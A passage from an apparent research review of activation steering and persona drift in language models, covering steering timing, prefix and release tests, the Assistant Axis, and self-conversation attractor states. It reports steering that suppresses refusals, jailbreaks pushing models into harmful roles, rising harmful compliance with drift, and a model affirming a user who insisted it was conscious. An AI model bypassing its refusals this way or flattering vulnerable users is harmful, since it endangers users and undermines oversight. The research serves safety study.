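| Second | 24 | 2.8% | −3.5 |
| Third | 8 | 8.3% | −2.4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 20.6% | −1.3 |
| Strongest (cos θ = 0.28) | 1 | at least 50% | at least 0 |

Liu interprets the steep rise in onset time at weak strengths as the edge of a continuous transition, below which the behavior was off. But if the five strengths are evenly spaced, the last column suggests a simpler explanation, in which the log-odds of switching rise almost linearly with strength, by 1.1 to 1.4 per step. On that trend, one step below the weakest strength would give a chance of about 0.2% per token and an onset of more than 300 tokens. In a shorter run, the behavior would look switched off even without a transition at that strength.

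A linear leaky integrator fits these onset times poorly. If the final shift is proportional to cos θ, and the behavior appears at a fixed level that the weakest steering only just reaches, then the onset at the strongest steering should be about half the onset at the second-weakest for any φ. The measured onset instead fell from 24 tokens at the second-weakest steering to 1 at the strongest. An integrator could still fit if its gain rose very steeply with steering strength.

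The evidence for random commitment is also limited, because the table gives only one number per steering strength. If the chance of switching is the same at every token, 75% of prompts should show the behavior by twice the onset time, which the full curves could test. Some prompts may also switch more easily than others, which would spread out the onsets even if nothing within a response were random.

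The arithmetic neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, did not turn addition into multiplication within the first six tokens at any of 13 strengths. The first products appeared at token 8, and onset stayed there for every cos θ from 0.45 to 0.70, although both leaky integration and random commitment predict earlier onset with stronger steering.

Liu argues that the switch is absent from the first token's probabilities and develops over about eight tokens. Some of this delay may arise just because the automatic check detects only the finished product, which a steered model writing "3 × 4 = 12" reaches after several tokens. The decisive token could be the multiplication sign, well before the onset that the check records. Measuring the log-odds of "×" against "+" at each token would show whether any effect builds up before then.

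When the effect appears also depends on which part of the behavior the experimenter measures. Liu steered neurons that suppress refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and tested each on 24 harmful requests. It was clear within the first few tokens that the model had not refused, but it took longer for answers to include the concrete, usable content that a stricter judge required. For the three neurons whose steering often produced such content, the share of answers containing it leveled off between tokens 96 and 128 and remained level up to token 256.

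Measuring collapse also requires care in long responses. Liu's usual check, the share of distinct word pairs, wrongly classified fluent answers longer than about 128 tokens as collapsed.

### Returning to the topic while steering continues

In some responses, the steered behavior stops even though the steering continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested five models on 38 "explain how" questions while boosting an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. A judge split each answer wherever the model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

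Llama-3.3-70B, for example, answered a question about probability by describing body positions, because that was the boosted feature. The judge gave this attempt 0. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and produced an explanation that scored 75, although it still included an out-of-place reference to optics. The rates by model were:

| Model | Steered responses | Started over | Started over and improved |
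|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,512 | at most 1.2% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4,914 | at most 1.2% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4,668 | at most 1.2% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4,948 | at most 1.2% | under 1% |

Without steering, none of 7,892 responses started over. The result does not depend on sparse autoencoders, since steering the largest model with vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the share of the largest model's responses that started over from 7.4% to 31.7%.

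These returns to the topic count against simple accumulation. In the leaky equation, a constant push keeps the average alignment shifted while it lasts. Noise could pull a response back for a moment, but it would not explain why the model generates text acknowledging a mistake and then starts over. Irreversible commitment also fails, because these responses switch back. The simplest way to fix that model is to add a chance of returning. With a 0.5% chance per token of leaving the topic and a 0.1% chance of coming back, the share of derailed responses levels off at 83% instead of 100%.

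The evidence for returns is strong in only one model, and even there about 96% of steered responses did not recover this way. But the judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a silent return. The experimenters tried a broader judge but dropped it because it gave high scores to answers that human raters did not consider recoveries.

The first-attempt scores have two peaks, one for answers on topic and one for derailed answers. If steering shifted every response by a similar amount, more answers should have mixed the two topics, so the peaks look like commitment. However, the scores combine many prompts and features. Some combinations may always derail while others never do, which could also produce two peaks. Repeatedly sampling a single prompt with a single feature would settle this.

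The experimenters also tested what triggers a restart. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers that had gone off topic and had the same model continue them without steering. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when steering stayed on for the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful. This complicates the explanation that each steered word only makes the next one more likely.

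A last experiment measured how much earlier text protects the rest of an answer. For 447 successful corrections, a judge scored new or existing text written under steering, using a different scale from the main test:

| Text before the scored part | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own answer up to its correction | 54.5 |

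On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement after a correction. The experimenters suggest that the rest may come from the correction's wording or from internal mechanisms that counteract steering. Selection probably contributes too, because they chose these 447 answers for having improved on the later attempt, which favors the last row over the second. The first two rows don't have this problem, and they show that the same steering has much less effect once the model has some on-topic text to continue.

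## Shortening, moving and switching off the steering

When a steered behavior lasts as long as the steering does, it may depend on continued steering, or it may be able to continue without it once early steering has started it. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by steering only a few tokens, starting the steering late, or stopping it partway through the response.

The leaky equation gives a baseline for the effect of build-up alone. With the earlier φ = 0.9 and g = 0.2, the shift from steering a single token falls from 0.2 to about 0.001 within 50 tokens. A slower leak preserves more of that shift, but it also lets continuous steering accumulate far more. For half of the one-token shift to survive 1,000 tokens, φ must be about 0.9993, and steering all 1,000 tokens would then produce a shift about 1,400 times as large as the half that remains. If steering one token works nearly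 as well as steering all of them, this kind of build-up cannot be the main reason steering works.

### Steering only the first few tokens

Zhu and Zhu tested this with prefix steering, which steers only a short span starting at the last prompt token. With a span of one, the experimenter edits only that token, and the model writes the whole response without further steering.

They used four models (Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, OLMo 3 7B and 32B) and five tasks. Three tasks concerned what the model says: responding safely to harmful requests, sounding positive, and being polite. The other two concerned the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem, which had to be in either a LaTeX box or plain text. The steering vectors were differences of means taken at the last prompt token. The researchers either added the vector or used COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the steering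 direction without changing its length.

For each condition, they picked the strength that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability. They measured capability by accuracy on the mathematics problems for the two format tasks, and by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, for the rest.

Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and usually reduced accuracy less. In OLMo 3 7B, steering a longer prefix added a little control but reduced accuracy by a growing amount. In some settings, the strongest control came from full steering or from schedules that weakened the steering gradually or adjusted it at each token, but none of these methods consistently beat short prefixes on both control and accuracy.

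Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to box them fits that tendency, while an instruction to write plain text has to overcome it.

The choice of strengths may have made full steering look worse than it is. For added vectors, the researchers tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of the residual stream. The single-neuron windows described earlier span about a fivefold range of strength, so tenfold steps can miss the best setting. This is less of a problem for COAST, where the researchers tried five angles between 10° and 90°.

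The format tasks are the hardest to explain with a sustained push. Responses could run to 4,096 tokens, and the judge accepted one only if its last line had the required form. Steering at the start still influenced that line after all the reasoning in between. The leaky equation with φ = 0.9 predicts that almost none of the original push would remain by then.

### Trading positions for strength

An edit to one token can resemble a longer prompt because of how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors it reads from earlier tokens:

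output = Σ aᵢvᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here vᵢ is the content that token i contributes and aᵢ is its attention weight before normalization. Appending a prompt token p adds one term to each sum. Suppose that the experimenter instead edits the last existing token, n, so that its weight and content become

a′ = aₙ + aₚ

v′ = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

Both sums are then the same as with the extra token, so the head's output is also the same. For example, if aₙ = 3 and aₚ = 1, the edited token needs a weight of 4 and a content vector of ¾vₙ + ¼vₚ.

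Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable edit exists whenever some change to the activation can alter the token's weight without altering its content. The proof covers one head at one layer, with the rest of the context fixed. There may be no edit that matches all heads at once, and an edit that works for one later token is only approximately right for many others.

They also derive a rule for replacing weak steering at many positions with stronger steering at one. If steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, its effect on a head's output is proportional to the strength times the total weight on the steered positions. Steering a set of positions S at strength λ therefore has the same effect as steering only position j at strength

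β* = λ · (Σ aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

Suppose a later token gives five steered positions attention weights of 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.25. Matching the effect of steering all five takes 2.5 times the strength if only the position with weight 0.10 is steered, and 12.5 times if only the one with weight 0.02 is. The match is less exact the more the steering vector raises or lowers the attention weights.

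Zhu and Zhu compared steering OLMo 3 7B at 128 positions with strength 0.1 to steering it at one position with various strengths. Over 100 examples, the single-position strength β* gave the smallest average mismatch in attention output of all the strengths they tried.

This rule is a form of integration because the contributions of the positions add up. But it describes only one token's attention to the context at one step. Attention weights change as the response grows, so no single β* holds for a whole response. The formula also leaves out the effect of the words that steering causes the model to write. For these reasons, Zhu and Zhu did not use it to choose strengths for their behavioral tests. In those tests, more strength partly made up for a shorter prefix.

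Steering fewer positions usually also allows a higher strength before the text breaks down. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* set the maximum strength at the point where most outputs started to become incoherent. In Gemma-2B-IT, the maximum was 3 when steering every token, 5 when steering all prompt tokens, and 50 when steering either the last prompt token or all output tokens. The Llama limits given earlier follow the same pattern.

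The number of steered positions can't explain this pattern alone, because steering every token of a response, up to 32 of them, had the same limit as steering one prompt token. One possible explanation is that in such short responses the model attends mostly to the prompt, so editing the whole prompt changes most of what it attends to. These limits are rough values chosen by experiment, and the limit for output tokens could well be lower in longer responses.

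### Starting late

If a brief push works by changing the model's course, its timing should matter. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with step-by-step reasoning in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They asked models to answer without explanations and boosted a few sparse-autoencoder features that are more active when a prompt asks for reasoning. They applied the boost only at the step that produces the first token.

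On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the models reasoned anyway and got many more answers right:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, first step steered | Prompt asks for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17 tokens) | 73.3% (83 tokens) | 79.3% (234 tokens) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12 tokens) | 88.8% (53 tokens) | 96.1% (268 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32 tokens) | 60.0% (141 tokens) | 61.1% (421 tokens) |
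| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5 tokens) | 70.9% (101 tokens) | 92.7% (181 tokens) |

In the two Llama models, boosting a single feature was enough. An example from Llama-3.1-8B suggests how. The most likely first tokens without steering were pieces of an answer, such as "$", "16" and "12", but steering made "Let" the most likely, a word that commonly begins an explanation.

He and colleagues then moved the one-step boost to later tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. When they boosted one feature, the effect dropped sharply after the first step and soon approached the unsteered level, but when they boosted ten, it weakened gradually. They conclude that a single feature can trigger reasoning early on, but that sustaining it depends on several.

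Much of the decline has a simpler explanation. Direct answers average 17 tokens, and some end after about three, so a late boost often comes after the model has written its answer or stopped. The experiment therefore shows that the boost has to come before the answer, but not that the model's internal state becomes harder to change. Applying the boost after forcing the model to begin with a few neutral words would distinguish between these explanations.

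Delay mattered much less when the steering recurred. *VERS* shortens the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by discouraging paragraphs that open with a doubt such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Its steering at paragraph breaks can start after a delay. In a screening run on 200 questions, the steering reduced the average length by these amounts:

| First token at which steering could start | Tokens saved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% |
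| 256 | 51.5% |
| 512 | 46.9% |
| 1,024 | 44.2% |

The unsteered answers averaged 3,856 tokens, so even the longest delay left plenty of paragraph breaks at which to steer. The model can start expressing doubt at any of them, and missing the early ones has little effect. By contrast, the first few words mostly determine whether the model explains or simply answers.

### Switching the steering off

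Prefix steering ends before the model has written much text. In a release test, the researcher waits until the behavior appears, then stops steering and checks whether the behavior continues. Liu ran this test with the arithmetic and English-to-Chinese neurons described earlier.

| Behavior | Share of prompts still showing it after release |
|---|---|
| Multiplying instead of adding | 0.08–0.33 |
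| Writing Chinese instead of English | 0.83–1.0 |

The arithmetic switch therefore mostly depended on continued steering, whereas the language switch mostly persisted without it. Liu then checked whether Chinese text alone could account for the persistence. Without steering, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when the response began with a Chinese opening, and on none of 12 when it began with an ordinary English one.

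Twelve prompts is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be chance. The 95% interval is roughly 65% to 99% for the Chinese openings and 0% to 24% for the English ones. The share for Chinese openings, 92%, also falls inside the range after release. The text alone is therefore enough to explain the persistence, without assuming that the neuron's push left a lasting internal state. Liu calls the effect "in-context momentum".

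The same explanation may fit the arithmetic result, because a half-written calculation is much weaker evidence for multiplication than a Chinese sentence is for another Chinese word. This is particularly true before the "×" appears, and the prompt's instruction is still to add. Switching off the steering just before the model writes "×" in some runs and just after in others would show whether the written sign keeps the model multiplying.

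### What carries the effect

Either the words written under steering or the vectors stored for attention could keep a behavior going after the push ends. Crossing them gives four conditions, and the language test has results for three:

| | Steered vectors still stored | No steered vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Text in Chinese | 0.83–1.0 (release test) | 0.92 (Chinese opening) |
| Text in English | not tested | 0 (English opening) |

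This interpretation assumes that the model kept its stored vectors after the steering was switched off, as it does in ordinary generation. The missing condition would show whether stored vectors can by themselves make the model switch from English to Chinese.

*VERS* tested stored vectors more directly, though for a different behavior, and found the very small effect mentioned earlier. It ran 789 steered answers from Qwen3-1.7B (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice with the words held fixed, once with the edits and once without. Apart from the tokens right after a steered break, the median token had the same probability in both runs, 99.1% of probabilities changed by less than 20%, and only 30 changed by more than a factor of ten.

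The effect is small, but the remaining 0.9% amounts to about 22 tokens per answer, and a shift of more than 20% could occasionally change the direction of a sentence. The set-up also limited the effect of stored vectors. *VERS* makes widely spaced edits to the stream after layer 20 of 28, so the edits can reach only the vectors stored by the last eight layers. Stored vectors may matter much more when every token is edited. *VERS* cites work by Kang and colleagues in which such edits added up until the output became incoherent after a few turns.

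Another experiment isolates what one edit does to the next step. From 200 correct solutions, *VERS* took one paragraph break before an ordinary paragraph and one before a paragraph that began with "Wait". The text up to the break stayed the same in every condition. The vectors came from a pair of models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other turns a description back into an activation. Rewriting the end of the description, so that it predicted either a doubt or a normal next step, gave the direction of the edit. The edit was a quarter as long as the activation, and the model then wrote 60 tokens. The next paragraph began with a doubt in these shares of cases:

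| Edit at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Toward doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Toward continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edit toward doubt raised the log-odds of doubt by 1.7 at ordinary breaks, and the edit toward continuing lowered them by 2.3 at the breaks before "Wait". The preceding text was identical, so the edited activation must have started the change. Together with the fixed-text comparison, this suggests that the edit changes the next few words and those words influence what follows, while the stored vectors add little.

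For doubt, however, the changed words do not seem to settle the matter for the rest of the answer, and *VERS* keeps steering. The finding that the effect did not fade comes from a test on 120 questions, in which the share of paragraphs that opened with a doubt stayed near zero throughout:

| Paragraph | No steering | Steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
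| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

These shares are much weaker evidence against build-up, because a share already at zero cannot fall further even if the log-odds keep dropping. The main evidence is the fixed-text comparison. The test also did not include stopping the steering halfway, so it doesn't show how soon doubts would then return.

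The effect of prefix steering on the format of a final answer is harder to explain through the text alone, because many lines of algebra can pass without any hint of whether the answer will be in a box. Zhu and Zhu built the vector for this task by comparing the last prompt token with and without a format instruction. An actual instruction works because later tokens can attend to it, and they might attend to the edited token in the same way when the model reaches the answer. But the opening lines may also contain clues, such as a plan or a style of notation, that make one format more likely.

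Zhu and Zhu suggest that either the generated text or a lasting internal state resembling a belief carries the effect, but they leave the question open. The four-way comparison would work here too. An experimenter could take the reasoning written after prefix steering, recompute all stored vectors from the same words without steering, and let the model write only the final line. If the format survives, the text carries it, and if not, the stored vectors do. Pairing unsteered reasoning with the edited prompt token would test whether the stored vectors can produce the format without the steered text.

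### Hysteresis and bifurcations

The language switch can easily look like hysteresis. Liu saw no switch to Chinese below a cosine of about 0.18, yet once the output is Chinese, it mostly stays Chinese without steering. On a plot of behavior against steering strength, the paths for increasing and decreasing strength would form a wide loop.

Whether this is hysteresis depends on what counts as the system. The Chinese opening produced the same persistence without any steering, so the result gives no reason to think that the model's activations alone have two stable states. The model and its growing text together could show hysteresis, but only if that combined system moves to one language or the other when it starts halfway between them. Openings that mix English and Chinese in different proportions could test this. Responses that quickly settle into one language, rather than continuing to mix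 the two, would support two stable states.

A single release to zero also gives only one point on the path down. Lowering the steering in steps, as described earlier, would give the rest. The experimenter could then repeat the descent with the steered text replaced by neutral text of equal length. If the gap between the paths up and down disappears, the steered text was sustaining the behavior. For arithmetic, the gap is probably small to begin with, because most prompts returned to addition when the steering was switched off.

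The clearest case of two stable states in a language model comes from the continuous-feedback system that Jones studied. This system has bifurcations, which are settings at which the set of stable long-run behaviors changes, for example when one stable loop is replaced by two. Each state in the system follows smoothly from the one before, whereas ordinary generation picks a single token at each step. In ordinary generation, a small difference in steering can disappear completely if the model picks the same token, or grow into a different text if it picks another. The bifurcations in Jones's system therefore do not imply that steered text has them too.

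## Measuring persona drift over a conversation

A model's behavior can also change without steering. Over a long conversation, a model may move away from the assistant character its developers trained, which researchers call persona drift. The user's messages and the model's own replies cause this drift, so it can't show how behavior responds to an added vector. But researchers can measure the drift along the same directions they use for steering, and see whether it builds up turn by turn or appears all at once.

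One method records the activations h of every token in a reply and averages their component along a persona direction v, which is (h · v)/|v|. This gives the model's position along v at each turn without interrupting the conversation, but it requires access to the activations. The other method asks the model the same questions before and during the conversation and compares the answers. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) turns each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and defines drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the earlier and later answers. Asking a question mid-conversation can change what follows, so *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the conversation for the questions and then discards it.

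### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction for the default persona of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and wrote five system prompts for each. Every role then answered 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 replies. A judge marked whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers averaged the activations over the replies to get a vector for each role. The axis is again a difference of means:

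v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully adopted roles)

A high position on this axis means that the model is close to its default persona. The subtraction would produce a direction even if that direction meant little, but the researchers also separately computed the main direction of variation among the role vectors, and it was similar to the axis. The cosine between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model, and the three models ordered the roles along this main direction in nearly the same way.

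Lu and colleagues assigned models 50 assistant-like roles, such as lawyer, and asked them questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, the models usually played the role while still identifying as an AI. The further the researchers steered them along the axis away from the assistant, the more often they took on another identity. In the role of a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen without steering and as Alex Carter, an experienced software developer, with steering. With stronger steering, it answered as "C-17", a coder who prays to "the god of the code". With the strongest steering, Llama's and Gemma's answers became theatrical and mystical.

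These curves are averages over many prompts, so they can hide abrupt flips.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, give some numbers for a related test. They steered Qwen3-32B while a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, told it to play a harmful character. Averaged over nine languages, the model gave clear and useful harmful help at these rates:

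| Steering strength (positive is toward the assistant) | Harmful help | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 57.7% | +0.31 |
| 0 | 51.1% | +0.04 |
| +0.75 | 22.9% | −1.21 |

Steering toward the assistant moved the log-odds about three times as much per unit of strength as steering away from it. The log-odds therefore don't change linearly with strength, but three points are too few to tell whether the slope changes or the log-odds jump at a threshold.

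### Which conversations drift

To measure drift without steering, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. They repeated this with three different models as the user, and gave the tested model no system prompt.

On average, the models stayed in the assistant's range throughout coding and writing conversations, apart from some drift by Gemma in writing. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they drifted well outside it. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users, although Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy.

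The model's position was lowest after users asked it to reflect on its own nature, demanded descriptions of its experience, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the model near its default.

In one case study, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious. The model hedged at first, but its position fell as the user pushed back. After the user said their family was worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

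### The latest message or a running sum

Lu and colleagues found evidence that drift does not accumulate from one reply to the next, even when the average position falls steadily. They embedded about 15,000 user messages per model and used each embedding to predict the next reply's position on the axis. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply.

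If instead each message moves the model from its current position, as in a running sum, the latest message should predict the change in position well but the position itself poorly. With ten unrelated and equally influential messages, the last one would account for nearly all of the last change but only a tenth of the variation in the final position.

The average position can fall steadily even if the effects of the messages don't accumulate. Suppose that a user's messages become more emotional at each turn, and that each message by itself puts the model at −1, −2, −3 and −4. Four accumulating pushes of −1 would produce the same positions. If the user then asks for a recipe and only the latest message matters, the model returns to about zero at once, whereas with accumulating pushes it would stay near −4 unless the recipe request pushed strongly the other way.

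This account is also consistent with the latest message predicting the change in position poorly, because the change depends on the previous message too. If a message accounts for 65% of the variation in position, and the effects of neighboring messages have a correlation of 0.55, the latest message should account for about 10% of the variation in the change.

A noisy running sum could produce similar numbers, however. Suppose that each conversation has its own constant push per turn, that any message reveals this push (a therapy message looks like therapy), and that noise makes up 90% of the variation in each turn's change in position. The latest message then explains 10% of the variation in that change. Because the pushes add up while the noise partly cancels, the latest message explains 53% of the variation in position by turn 10. The regression is therefore stronger evidence against a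 simple sum of unrelated messages than against a sum of similar ones. Lu and colleagues note that the user's message depends on the conversation so far.

One of their case studies suggests that earlier turns matter somewhat, though it is a single conversation. A jailbreak prompt instructed Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and the model's position dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for explanations raised it. The model returned to the assistant's range only after several explanations, and then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. If its position depended only on the latest message, the return would not have taken several turns.

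### Position and harmful answers

Drift matters for safety if a model far from its default persona behaves worse. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns at different positions. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and measured how often the model complied.

Openings further from the assistant persona led to more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. Position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the harmful-answer rate. The study reports no threshold, but either a gradual increase or a blurred threshold could produce correlations of this size.

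Differences between roles make a single cutoff for harmful behavior unlikely. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Distance from the assistant seems to make harmful behavior possible, and the role influences whether it happens. These positions came from assigned roles, so the same rates may not apply to a model that drifts to the same position over a conversation.

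### When the direction changes its meaning

A falling position along a direction shows persona drift only if the direction keeps the same meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They replayed a conversation about AI consciousness and checked the direction throughout. Basic science answers stayed on the correct sides, but answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" swapped sides. In some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points in the conversation.

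Lampinen and colleagues did not test the Assistant Axis, but their result means that position alone is not enough to establish drift. Language is another source of error. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis in each of 31 languages, and the cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The default persona was also further from the assistant end of the English axis in languages with less text on the web. A change of language mid-conversation could therefore look like drift.

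In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument in which two models took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, and recorded the tested model's activations in both roles. After a few turns, the representation swung back and forth with the role. Accumulated pushes could produce this pattern only if those from the two sides kept canceling, so a response to the current role is the simpler explanation.

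### Drift that appears early

Much longer conversations test accumulation better, because a small effect per turn would have time to grow. Ding and colleagues collected 57 real sessions of programmers working with AI coding agents, some with thousands of steps. At various points they asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant, which tends to disclaim preferences. They compared each score with the score for an answer given after meaningless filler of the same length.

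The gap had appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Most tests gave the model a fixed amount of earlier text, which could hide a slow build-up, but full-length histories produced the same pattern. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had similar effects, so the presence of real work mattered more than its order or length.

Over the first 1,500 steps of one session, some models started to drift almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one barely drifted at all. Drift that starts late could come from either a threshold or a gradual build-up. Among the newer models in the September 2026 round, Opus 5 had the largest gap, at 1.20, and GPT-6 had almost none.

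Coding agents replace old text with a summary when a session becomes too long. The average change over 169 such replacements was −0.03, although they should reduce drift if the amount of text causes it. But a single exchange of about 78 tokens brought the scores back to near the maximum for nearly all models. That exchange told the model it had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the answers to some of the questions. Restating the instructions worked equally well, so the effect was not specific to persona.

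The size of the gap is uncertain, because five judges disagreed about whether the gap, averaged over sessions, was positive or negative. The comparison between models was more stable. Ding and colleagues also could not reproduce the scores by steering along one candidate axis, so a model's answers and its position on an axis may measure different things.

### Does drift level off?

Drift that appears early and then stays put suggests a balance between the push from context and something that pulls the model back. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose such a balance for a model's drift from its task. They measured divergence D, the difference between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. They then fitted a line to the changes between turns:

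D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

If b is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise, with a resting level at −a/b. The share of any deviation that carries over to the next turn is 1 + b, which plays the same role as the persistence φ in the leaky equation. In an eight-turn writing task, where the user's requests increasingly conflicted with the original rules, the fits were:

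| Model | Reminders of the rules | b | Carried over (1 + b) | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force. But numbers that scatter independently around a fixed average also give a slope of −1, with an R² of 0.5, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. The larger model without reminders had a slope of −1.05 and an R² of 0.49. Its divergence therefore looks independent from one turn to the next, with no gradual approach to a level.

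The last row would even imply swings that grow from turn to turn instead of a stable level, but this is probably noise because an eight-turn run contains only seven changes. The results are still evidence against divergence that keeps growing, at least over eight turns. In a second test, where models played customers of shops and airlines, reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

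### Reminders and assigned personas

Drift seemed fast and progressive in earlier work. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Li's team suggested that the model pays less attention to its original instructions as the conversation gets longer. The prompt assigned the persona in this case, so the drift may take the model back toward its default rather than away from it.

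Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, followed such a persona for longer. Four models played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, and four judges rated the visible symptoms from 0 to 54 after every fourth message. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

The decline was not a straight line. It averaged 2.4 points per checkpoint after the second one, which implies a drop of about 8 points between the first and second. It therefore slowed down without leveling off, although a score of 7.6 leaves little room to fall further. The researchers tested several kinds of reminder, either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far:

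| Reminder | Timing | Change per checkpoint | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −2.39 | 7.6 |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | −1.86 | 10.9 |
| Two general sentences | Triggered by drift | −1.74 | 10.6 |
| Full persona description | Fixed | −1.56 | 13.2 |
| Full persona description | Triggered by drift | −1.47 | 12.9 |
| Instructions about the behavior that had drifted | Triggered by drift | −0.32 | 18.9 |

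The content of the reminders made a consistent difference to the score, but their timing did not. Leins and colleagues showed each reminder to the model for one reply and then removed it, so the fixed schedule is also a small test of whether the effect lasts after removal. On average, the score fell by 0.55 points in intervals with a general reminder and rose by 0.82 in intervals with the full description. It fell by about 5 points in intervals without a reminder. The reply written under the reminder stayed in the conversation, but it did not keep the persona in place for long. The comparison is imperfect because the intervals without reminders include the steep initial drop.

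When two models exchange messages, some of their drift comes from how software presents the conversation. Luo and Laban relabeled the history given to each model, marking its own messages "self" and the other model's "partner". In conversations of up to 20 messages, this reduced drift in all three models they tested and, according to human raters, eliminated cases where one model began to mirror the other. The messages stayed in the same order, so part of the earlier drift came from confusion about who had said what.

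### Models talking to each other

When two copies of a model talk, each copy's reply becomes the other's next prompt, so small tendencies can reinforce one another. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of its conversations with itself moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to symbolic exchanges with a very small vocabulary.

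Ko and Geiping looked for attractor states, patterns that conversations settle into regardless of topic, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects. They embedded every reply and removed the part that depended on the topic. Conversations between copies of the same model began in a region of the embedding space shared across models and moved toward one typical of that model. They found a similar pattern when they gave the models neutral roles instead of sides to debate, and when they repeated the runs for selected models.

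Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence for model-specific end states than it looks. The score is the average squared distance from a model's final replies to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own. They treat any value above 1 as separation, but the score can never fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 1.84, less than identical groups would. The case for these end states therefore rests more on the plotted paths and the repeated runs.

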